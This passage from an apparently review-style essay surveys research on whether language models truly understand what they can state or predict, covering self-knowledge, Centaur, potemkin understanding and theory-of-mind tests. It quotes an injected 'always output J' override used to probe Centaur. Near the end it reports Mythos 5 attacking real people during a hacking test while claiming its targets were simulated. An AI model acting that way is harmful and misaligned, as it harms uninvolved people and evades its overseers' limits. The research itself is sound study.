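After training on trivia alone, the model was very good at telling which arithmetic problems it would get right, but its probabilities were badly calibrated. A well-calibrated model correctly answers 70% of the questions to which it assigns a 70% probability of being right. On story completion, the model gave low probabilities to nearly everything and did worse than if it had always predicted 50%. Some of the skill therefore carried over to new tasks, but the ability to rank questions by how likely it was to get them right carried over better than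 calibration.

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the training questions included none. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. The topic was equally obscure both times, so P(IK) didn't depend on obscurity alone. On word problems, correct hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones did, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it.

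The most obvious cue a predictor could use is how hard a question is for anyone. To separate general difficulty from a model's own knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of equal size on different pretraining text. Model A alone could answer 650 of the trivia questions, and model B alone could answer 826. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, the two models should have given about the same probabilities on these questions. On the questions only A could answer, A's average was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those only B could answer, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. The predictions therefore reflected some self-knowledge, but it changed them by only about six percentage points.

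Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no sign that a model predicts its own correctness better than another model can. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict from an exam question alone whether it would answer correctly, and 77.6% of its predictions were right. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another company, predicted Llama's correctness just as well after the same training (78.2%). They also trained a small model on the records of eight others. It predicted the successes of an unseen ninth model slightly better than a predictor trained on that model's own record. The small model transferred less well to new kinds of questions. When it went from exam questions to trivia, it distinguished correct from incorrect answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its probabilities were off by 0.105 on average instead of 0.023. Adjusting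 them with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) compared 20 models in pairs, concentrating on questions that one model predicted it could answer and the other predicted it couldn't. An average over all exam questions could hide a little self-knowledge, because it includes the many questions that both models get right. When the predictions differed, the model that predicted success hardly did better, after adjusting for overall ability. On factual questions, the models' predictions largely agreed about what was difficult, and differed mainly in how difficult a question had to be before a model predicted failure. Mathematics was an apparent exception, but Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were trying to solve the problems when asked whether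 they could.

Moran and Whiting asked the models for a plain yes or no, so they may have missed a signal that a trained output like P(IK) would pick up. Indeed, a simple classifier using surface features of the models' reasoning about their confidence matched or beat the models' own verdicts on three of six benchmarks. But all three studies attribute most of the skill to identifying questions that are hard for language models in general. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that models are also still often overconfident and poorly calibrated when the domain changes.

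### Centaur and the instruction to press J

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 experiments. In these experiments, some 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw, and which key they pressed. Training scored only the model's predictions of the participants' responses, so Centaur learned to predict choices rather than to complete the instructions.

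Binz and colleagues measured success by the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the choice a person actually made. A perfect predictor would score 0, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. For participants who were not in the training data, Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the fine-tuning 0.58, and models that cognitive scientists had designed for the particular tasks 0.56. Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in the training data at all:

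| Unseen experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt by magic carpet | The story (the training data had the same task with spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm, a choice between three sources of reward | The number of options (the training data had two, or more than three) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test | The whole domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

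On the magic carpet task, a score of 0.51 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's choice a probability of about 60%, compared with 54% for the specialised model. The specialised model for Maggie's farm was a weak baseline. Its settings came from a task with two options, and its score was not much better than the 1.10 expected from guessing among three options. Centaur beat Llama on all three experiments, so it had learned something about human choices from fine-tuning that was useful outside the training experiments. The scores don't show whether it had learned to understand the tasks or had picked up habits that people show in many experiments, such as repeating their last choice.

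In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best, by removing information that a participant would need. In one task, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens, pressing I to accept a tree and J to reject it, and use their points to learn which trees grow well in each garden. Liu and Ding made three altered versions of the transcripts. One omitted the instructions, another kept only the keys pressed, and the third replaced the instructions with a command to "always output the character J" on seeing the double angle bracket that comes before every choice, and to put this rule above all others.

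Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the command about J. Given only the sequence of keys, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The test with the letter J doesn't support this conclusion well. Centaur's task is to predict what somebody did, and the participants had never received that command. Once a transcript shows a person pressing I as well as J, following the command would make predictions of that person's next choice worse, so even a predictor that understood it perfectly should ignore it. This doesn't apply to the first choice in each transcript, when nothing has yet contradicted the command, but one choice has little effect on the score for a long session. A fairer test would give the command to real participants. If most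 of them pressed J, a predictor that understood instructions should predict J from the start, unlike one that relied on people's usual habits.

The transcripts with only the keys are better evidence. Cognitive scientists had designed the specialised models around the information in each task, yet on two tasks Centaur predicted better than those models from the keys alone. Beating them is therefore not evidence that Centaur understood a task. But on every task, Centaur predicted significantly better from the original transcripts than from any of the altered ones, so it does use more than the sequences of keys.

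*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why such habits predict so well. Someone might play one of two slot machines for 55 rounds, notice that it has stopped paying, and play the other for the remaining 45 (these numbers are invented). The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. It misses only the switch, the one choice that shows the person has learned something.

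Namazova and colleagues then let Centaur make its own choices in a task of this kind. Centaur had predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama had, but it was worse than Llama at switching machines when the rewards changed, and in some runs it never switched. Binz and colleagues had reported more human-like play on another task with two machines, where Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. People's choices on that task depend on how many rounds are left, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's did not. They also tried a card-sorting test absent from Centaur's training data, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, so Centaur's success in some new domains does not extend to all of them.

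Even where Centaur predicts well, other systems can predict about as well by different means. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave language models that had not been fine-tuned on human choices access to simulated examples of how rewards work in the spaceship task. Some came close to Centaur's score, although the comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate the probabilities by sampling answers. They conclude that a good fit to human behaviour is no evidence that a system works as people do.

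### Models that predict their own behaviour

A model that correctly predicts its own behaviour may have special knowledge of itself, or it may just know how AI assistants usually behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with nine evaluations of behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules. One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, with a separate rate for each exam subject. They asked the models to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 for a perfect match in pattern and 0 for no relationship.

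They also needed to know how much of a model's behaviour was its own. Let *r* be the correlation between one model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models. Let *c* be the highest correlation that any predictor could reach, which is below 1 because the measurements are noisy. The share of the behaviour that is specific to the model is then

1 − (*r*/*c*)²

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, and dividing *r* by *c* before squaring corrects for noise. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, then (0.6/0.8)² is about 0.56, so the model shares about 56% of the pattern with the others and the remaining 44% is specific to that model.

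This share was about 0.04 for which exam subjects a model is good at, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. A model could therefore predict its own results almost perfectly without knowing anything about itself. At the other extreme, the share was about 0.97 in tests of whether an AI agent breaks the policy it has been given. Blandfort and Pawar use these figures only to rank the evaluations, because the values depend on which models are compared. The figures are also upper bounds on what self-knowledge could explain, since a model may have stable quirks that it cannot report.

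When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.28, when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", and higher still, at 0.35, when a model's behaviour was predicted from the average of other models' predictions about themselves. Naming the model did have a clear effect where a high rate would be harmful, with models that had seen only the description predicting rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

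The two tests about breaking a policy are the most interesting, because they had so much for self-knowledge to predict. On these tests, questions about the model itself worked better than questions about agents in general (0.11 and 0.22, against −0.09 and 0.02). However, other models' answers about themselves worked about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21), so the advantage is hard to attribute to private knowledge. These tests are also difficult for any predictor, since the models saw only the start of a long interaction.

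The results don't rule out some self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that the other models' behaviour could predict, predictions based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with what was left. They point out that a model could achieve this simply by reading the questions well. More capable models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at predicting themselves, though the uncertainty was large enough to hide a small improvement. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before fine-tuning.

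### Open problems in mathematics

The systems discussed so far had to produce only a probability, a rate or a key, which a cue can often supply. A mathematical proof is much harder to produce from cues because every step has to be right. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 are therefore the strongest behavioural evidence for a general capacity. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems solved dozens of them within a few months, alone or with people. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

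On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. For 42% of the problems, the results included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which might be found by searching through many cases.

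Nobody had solved these problems before, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. A cue such as "conjectures that experts believe are usually true" might predict whether a statement is true, but it wouldn't provide a proof. Guessing the steps one at a time would not work either. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a superficial cue gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others (again, these numbers are invented). The whole proof would then be right about once in 38,000 attempts. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens (pieces of words). At 5,000 tokens per attempt, even 20 million would allow only 4,000 attempts.

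There is also some direct evidence that the model used the same idea for different purposes. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his: replacing a manifold (a space that looks like ordinary flat space close up) with an object from ergodic theory, a different field. He found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". To use the trick in both solutions, the model had to work out what followed from it in each, which takes much more than recognising that a text is about manifolds.

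We can therefore reasonably say that some AI systems have a general capacity in mathematics. OpenAI's model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, and its failures on the rest are little evidence against this because no mathematician had solved those either. We can infer much less about other concepts from these results. A system could be excellent at proving theorems and still classify text as toxic based on swear words, or predict its own behaviour from general information about AI assistants.

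They also don't show what mechanism the model used. The model may have one reusable mechanism for manifolds or many separate routines. It may also do much of its reasoning in writing, by writing down a definition and then working from the text, as people do on paper. Any of these could produce the same proof, and Lean checks only the proof. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for just ten of the results, and even complete records of what the model wrote would not include its activations. To find out whether Sauer's trick depends on the same internal computation in both solutions, researchers would have to disable the computation behind it in one problem and test whether the model could still use the trick in the other.

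## Tests that ask a model to use what it can state or predict

Researchers test whether a model can use a concept in more than one way by asking it to define the concept and then apply it, or to predict what someone will do and then act on the prediction. If the model manages only the first task, its ability is narrower than that success suggested, unless the failure has another cause, such as a slip or a badly written question.

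### Why an exam may be valid only for people

An exam covers a tiny part of what a student should be able to do. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work anyway because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

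They turn this into a definition. Take all the texts that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each text *x* the value 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. Let *g* be the correct interpretation and *F* the set of all interpretations that a person might have. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of texts for which the following holds:

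if *f* is in *F* and *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *g*

A person who is right about the keystones is right about everything. Suppose that people misunderstand haikus in only two ways, and that a model misunderstands them in a third.

| Interpretation | Is a 5-8-5 poem about a frog a haiku? | Is a 5-7-5 poem about a frog a haiku? | Is a 5-7-5 poem about snow a haiku? |
|---|---|---|---|
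| Correct | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human mistake: the middle line has eight syllables | Yes | No | No |
| Human mistake: any poem of three lines will do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model's mistake: 5-7-5, but never about snow | No | Yes | No |

The 5-8-5 poem alone is a keystone set, because either human mistake leads to the wrong answer about it. The model gives the right answer and so passes the exam, but it will reject every haiku about snow. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. Each text that such a model gets wrong is a potemkin. An exam designed for people is a valid test of a model if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do.

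Researchers used to draw narrower conclusions from test results. If a program classified X-rays well, they concluded that it could classify X-rays of that kind, not that it understood vision. It is still safe to conclude that a language model that does well on an exam will do well on other questions from the same exam. But people usually want to use the model for other tasks, and an exam score supports conclusions about those only if there are no potemkins. A potemkin is a case where a model answers the test questions about a concept correctly without understanding the concept.

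### Defining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how common potemkins are by testing seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked the models to define each concept, treating a correct definition as the keystone, and then gave them tasks that required using the concepts. They collected 3,159 labelled data points in all. The material included poems from recent competitions, game theory examples written by economics students, and 40 posts that behavioural scientists labelled from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

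In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But it supplied a word that did not rhyme when asked to complete a poem in that scheme. It correctly answered that the word did not rhyme when asked to check it.

The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The potemkin rate is based on the share of wrong answers about concepts that a model had defined correctly:

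| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generating | Invent a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate for classifying is twice the error rate. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make a rate of 1 mean that a model did no better than guessing. This is reasonable if the errors come from guessing. A model that knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest gets (1 − *k*)/2 of all the questions wrong, and doubling this gives 1 − *k*, the share it does not know. But a model with a definite but mistaken idea of slant rhyme isn't guessing, and doubling its errors has no clear meaning.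 The doubling also makes classifying look like the hardest task, although the models made the fewest mistakes on it.

A correct definition may be too little to count as a keystone. A teacher would want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before believing that he understood it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried larger keystone sets, which also required several correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten further questions right. The larger sets helped only modestly. However, the ten-question requirement is strict, since a model that is right 90% of the time would meet it in only about 35% of cases if its mistakes were independent.

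Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a consistent but wrong idea of a concept or several conflicting ones. They asked each model to write an example or a counterexample of a concept, and then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model's answer didn't match what it had been asked to write. The average score was 0.22, which means about 11% of the answers didn't match. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o (a score of 0.64) but only 1.5% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini (0.03).

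A second automated procedure started from exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five more questions about the same concept, answer them, and grade its own answers. Because models might approve of everything they had written, they also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade those. The grades were wrong 31% of the time, which doubles to a potemkin rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, but the procedure doesn't count wrong answers that the model accepts.

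That reasoning assumes that the new questions are sound and that every mistake reflects a misunderstanding of the concept. The results for o3-mini cast some doubt on these assumptions. The model almost never contradicted itself about its own examples, but its potemkin rate in the second procedure was 0.66, which means that a third of its grades were wrong. Both results can be accurate, since the procedures covered different concepts. But part of the second figure may reflect the difficulty of writing an answer that is only slightly wrong and then spotting the error.

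### Slips, bad questions and human gaps

People have these gaps too. Plenty of students can recite the definition of iambic pentameter and then write a line that doesn't scan, and some pass exams by memorising definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. Their rhyme example is good because it is hard to imagine a person explaining the scheme, breaking it in a short poem and then immediately seeing that the word doesn't rhyme. But they did not give the same tasks to people, so we can't compare the 27.5% and the 40% with a human error rate.

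The definition of potemkin understanding makes no allowance for slips, because one wrong answer is enough to show that *f* differs from *g*. By that standard, a pupil who understands division but drops a carry in a long number has potemkin understanding of division. The results on incoherence raise another problem, because a model that counts a pair of words as a slant rhyme when it writes them but not when it judges them doesn't have a single interpretation *f* that could be right or wrong.

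Repeating a question is one way to tell a slip from missing competence. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 70% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in four attempts. A model that lacks the competence will keep failing unless the answer is easy to guess. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports both the share of physics problems solved at least once in four attempts and the average score over those attempts. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, solved more than 90% of the problems in every corrected set at least once. The average is a better guide to how far one can rely on a single answer.

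Experts who checked apparent errors by leading models on six physics benchmarks found faults in the benchmarks in 63% of the cases they audited. That percentage can't be assumed to hold for questions about poems or biases. But when a model defines a concept correctly and then disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong. This is a real possibility when the key records a person's opinion about whether someone on Reddit was overreacting.

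### The same test with puzzles, on models of 2026

All seven models in the study of definitions date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the same design to newer models, using the puzzles that Chollet proposed as a measure of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

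Beger and colleagues reasoned that someone who has grasped the rule should be able to do other things with it. They gave the models five further tasks:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one

On 400 well-known puzzles, the five models produced the correct grid between 63% and 89% of the time. They succeeded at all five further tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points for each model. The models' ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the correct grid about equally often, but Gemini passed all five further tasks on 58% of the puzzles and Claude on 38%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 produced the correct grid least often of the five, yet it passed all the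 further tasks as often as Claude.

Some of this drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each of five independent tasks 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models' rate of passing all five was 7 to 19 points higher than their single-task scores would imply if the tasks were independent, because a puzzle that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others.

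Slips also account for some of the failures. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both, so in the second run it failed 39 puzzles that it had passed in the first. Beger and colleagues retested it on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tasks again, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. They correctly conclude that varying the task finds more failures than repeating it, but the difference is small. Without the task of inventing a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most failures on these puzzles therefore look like the kind that occurs whenever a model has to do something several times. That may not hold for puzzles on which a model fails the same task every time.

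Beger and colleagues regard one result as direct evidence of potemkins. They took cases in which a model had written a program that solved the puzzle's examples but had then given a wrong answer in another task, and ran the program to find the answer it implied. The program's answer matched the model's wrong answer only 21% of the time. The models were therefore departing from a rule they had stated correctly, rather than consistently applying a slightly mistaken one.

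This is less surprising than it sounds, because any wrong answer must disagree with a program that expresses the correct rule, whatever caused the mistake. The result rules out the explanation that the program was subtly wrong too, but the mistakes could still be slips. Each task also began in a new conversation, so a model could not see the program it had written and had to find the rule again. The examples in a puzzle sometimes fit more than one rule, and a model may have settled on a different one the second time. Beger and colleagues also ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort to save money.

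The error rates on single questions are more encouraging. GPT-5.4 misjudged about 2% to 8% of individual pairs of grids, depending on the type of pair. The hardest were wrong solutions that people had produced, which often come from a plausible misreading of the rule. These error rates are much lower than the 27.5% in the earlier study, but the material is too different to treat the drop as a measure of progress.

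The models did far worse on 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues designed. No model passed all five tasks on more than 8% of these puzzles. However, the models could write a correct program for only 6% to 25% of them, so in most cases they had not stated the rule, and failing to use it does not count as a potemkin. The 400 older puzzles have been public for years, and some of the models had trained on them. That training may have helped more with the original task than with the others, in which case familiarity would partly explain the gap on the older puzzles.

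### Predicting an opponent and beating it

Riemer and colleagues, who believe that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, divide theory of mind in a similar way. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do, and functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's behaviour to that agent during the interaction. They say we take it for granted that the two go together in people.

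They measure literal theory of mind by the share of the other agent's moves that a model predicts correctly. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the difference between what the best possible player would have earned against this particular agent and what the model earned:

regret per round = (points of the best player − points of the model) / number of rounds

Their simplest test is a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best strategy is to always play paper, which earns 1 point a round. Playing at random earns 0 on average, so it has a regret of 1.

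Riemer and colleagues also calculated what a model's regret would have been if it had acted on its own predictions. Suppose the opponent plays rock. If the model wrongly predicts scissors, its best reply is rock, which draws and scores 1 point less than a win. If it wrongly predicts paper, its best reply is scissors, which loses and scores 2 points less than a win. A wrong prediction therefore adds about 1.5 points of regret on average. Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves correctly, so if it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 3.2% × 1.5, or about 0.05 points a round. Its actual regret was 0.97 points a round, almost as high as a random player's.

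| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple program that keeps a table of past rounds | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

It is doubtful that Llama was predicting an opponent at all, even though this result separates predicting from using very clearly. After twenty rounds in which the other player chose "Rock", a model trained to continue text is likely to predict "Rock" again, even if it has no representation of a player who might be beaten. The results for Mistral's model Mixtral support this doubt. It predicted 96.7% of the moves correctly when Riemer and colleagues used the probabilities it assigned to the next word, but only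 59.6% when they put the question to it in words. When they asked it to reason first, it predicted 33.5%, which is no better than guessing. A change of format can cause errors even when a model has the relevant information, but a model that had identified that its opponent only plays rock would probably still be able to state it.

The model's own moves may not have been attempts to win, either. Llama 2 70B had no instruction tuning, so it was again continuing a record of a game, and in most such records both players vary their moves. The instruction-tuned Chat version predicted the opponent a little worse and played a little better. Playing all three moves equally often is also the textbook strategy, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues are right that it is a poor reply to someone who always plays rock, but a model that copies this strategy may still be able to use its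 predictions.

Riemer and colleagues also had Mixtral write down its prediction of the opponent's move and then choose its own move with that prediction in view. Its regret was still 0.64, although 92% of the predictions were right. They told the newer Llama 3 70B the move that the opponent was about to make. Its regret was 0.24, and 0.15 when the prompt also stressed that it should maximise its reward. Both results are much better than 0.97, but worse than the 0.08 of the simple program, which had to discover the opponent's habit for itself. Since Llama 3 had been told the opponent's move, its mistakes must have been in choosing the reply. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the long record of earlier rounds was the main obstacle. Leaving the table of points out of the prompt reduced the regret to 0.10, which suggests that the extra text did more harm than good.

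DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B, a fairly small reasoning model, showed the opposite pattern, playing slightly better than the simple program while predicting the opponent's moves badly. A model can evidently choose the right reply without being able to state the prediction that would justify it, so a poor prediction score doesn't prove that a model can't adapt. The model did not play well against every opponent. In rock, paper, scissors, it had a regret of 0.91 against an opponent that played tit for tat, copying its partner's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game about whether to cooperate, it correctly predicted the same kind of opponent's moves 89% of the time but still had a regret of 4.8 points a round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program.

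By early 2025, a small model had closed the gap when playing an opponent that never changes its move, so it would be surprising if the much stronger models of 2026 failed at this. The results for tit for tat are a better guide to what may remain difficult, because the model's own move determines what the opponent does next, and the model needs more than a correct prediction to choose well.

### From what people know to what they do

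Simple games leave some doubt about whether a model is thinking about another mind. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses everyday stories instead. In one, the crisps inside a can of Pringles have gone mouldy, and Mary takes the can from a supermarket shelf to the till. Each of the 1,147 stories has three questions. For this one, the model is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

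The stories never mention what anyone sees or believes, so a model has to infer that nobody can see inside a closed can. Three people checked every story. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of them. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
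| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Nearly all of these models correctly answer that Mary is unaware of the mould, but many then predict that she will behave as if she had seen it. A score of 9.6% on the last question is too low to come from guessing. Claude 3 Opus almost always called Mary's purchase unreasonable, perhaps because it took the question to be whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea, regardless of what Mary knew. The question about what she will do is harder to misread, so the lower scores on it are stronger evidence. People also answered the three types of question more consistently than the models did.

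Newer models have not closed this gap just by being newer. GPT-5 came out more than a year after Claude 3 Opus and has the same score for predicting what people will do. Writing out reasoning before answering doesn't reliably close the gap either, since GPT-5 does this and did worse than two earlier reasoning models.

Gu and colleagues also tried to help the models by putting each model's own answer about what Mary knows into the prompt before asking the next question. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score from 67.0% to 96.9% and its judgement score from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o's behaviour score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, but its judgement score rose only from 15.3% to 42.2%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state helped very little, and asking the models to think step by step had mixed effects.

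Claude could therefore draw the right conclusion from Mary's ignorance when reminded of it, but failed to use that fact unprompted. One of GPT-4o's answers, about a neighbour who sees a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, shows how this can happen. GPT-4o reasoned that because the box contains a dangerous snake, the neighbour would be concerned for her safety and call animal control. The answer did not address how the neighbour could know about the snake. The reminder also indicates which fact matters, so the improved scores overstate what the model can do by itself. Using a concept without being told that it is relevant is a large part of having a general capacity.

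### Forecasting a conversation from a state of mind

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder version of the task with real conversations in which people counselled, comforted or tried to persuade each other. In one part, a model reads a conversation and chooses the best of four descriptions of what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how trustworthy they think the other person is. In the other part, the model sees only such a description and chooses which of four continuations of the conversation fits it.

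Most of the 14 models were good at inferring states of mind but very bad at using them to predict what would happen next. GPT-5 chose the right description about 95% of the time but the right continuation only about 16% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, was the exception, scoring about 98% and 83%.

A model that couldn't connect a state of mind with a conversation would score about 25% by chance, so something must have drawn the models that scored well below that towards the wrong options. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-4o write the wrong options to closely resemble the right one. When they replaced the wrong options with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's scores rose to between 62% and 95%. They conclude that the models had been relying on topic and wording. The results fit that conclusion, but because the original options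 were so similar, each question also depended on a fine judgement about which continuation fit best.

Even people found that judgement hard. The workers who checked the questions agreed only moderately, and Yadav and colleagues had to discard almost half of the forecasting questions. A professional counsellor answered 20 of the remaining questions and got them all right, while an expert on the research team got 16, the same score as Gemini 3 Pro. Twenty questions are too few for a reliable estimate of how far people are ahead. Untrained participants did not attempt the forecasting questions, and on the supposedly easier task of inferring states of mind they scored between 24% and 32%, which is close to guessing. Either they weren't paying attention or the test measures something more specialised than the ordinary ability to understand other people.

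Yadav and colleagues also gave Gemini's written reasoning to weaker models, after masking any direct mention of the answer. Mistral 24B's score rose from 6% to 60%, but hardly changed when it was given GPT-5's reasoning instead. They take this to show that Gemini has a method that other models can use. Gemini's reasoning may equally have given the answer away, because it still explained why the other options were wrong. GPT-5's reasoning could not have helped in that way, since it usually led to a wrong answer.

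### When a model does not act on what it can say

The most serious recent example comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated repetitions, the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies.

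Mythos 5 was one of the most capable models of its time, and there is no reason to think it understood harm poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues report that during the attacks it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It may have failed to recall a fact it could have stated if asked, as GPT-4o did with the snake. Or it may have recalled the fact and found a reason to disregard it because the task rewarded success. Both would produce the same score, but a reminder would help in the first case and might not in the second.

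A third possibility, which applies to all tests of this kind, is that the model has one routine for answering questions about a concept and another for using it, rather than a single concept that it sometimes fails to use. Pretraining text contains many definitions of slant rhyme, and a model can learn to reproduce them without learning anything that helps it rhyme. Researchers have found a model that describes the schoolbook method of addition when asked how it added two numbers, although its internal computation works differently.

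The success of Gu and colleagues' reminders is compatible with both a neglected concept and separate routines. Once the words "Mary is not aware of the mould" are in the prompt, any routine that predicts behaviour from a text can use them, even if it has no access to whatever produced the answer in the first place. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to find out whether the model's activations already carry the fact that Mary doesn't know about the mould while it is wrongly predicting that she will report it, and if so, whether the prediction depends on that fact.

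## Probes trained in one domain and tested in another

Researchers train probes to find out whether a model's activations encode a fact that the model fails to use, such as that Mary doesn't know about the mould. Truth is a good example because researchers have tested truth probes on negated sentences, sums, moral statements and several kinds of lie.

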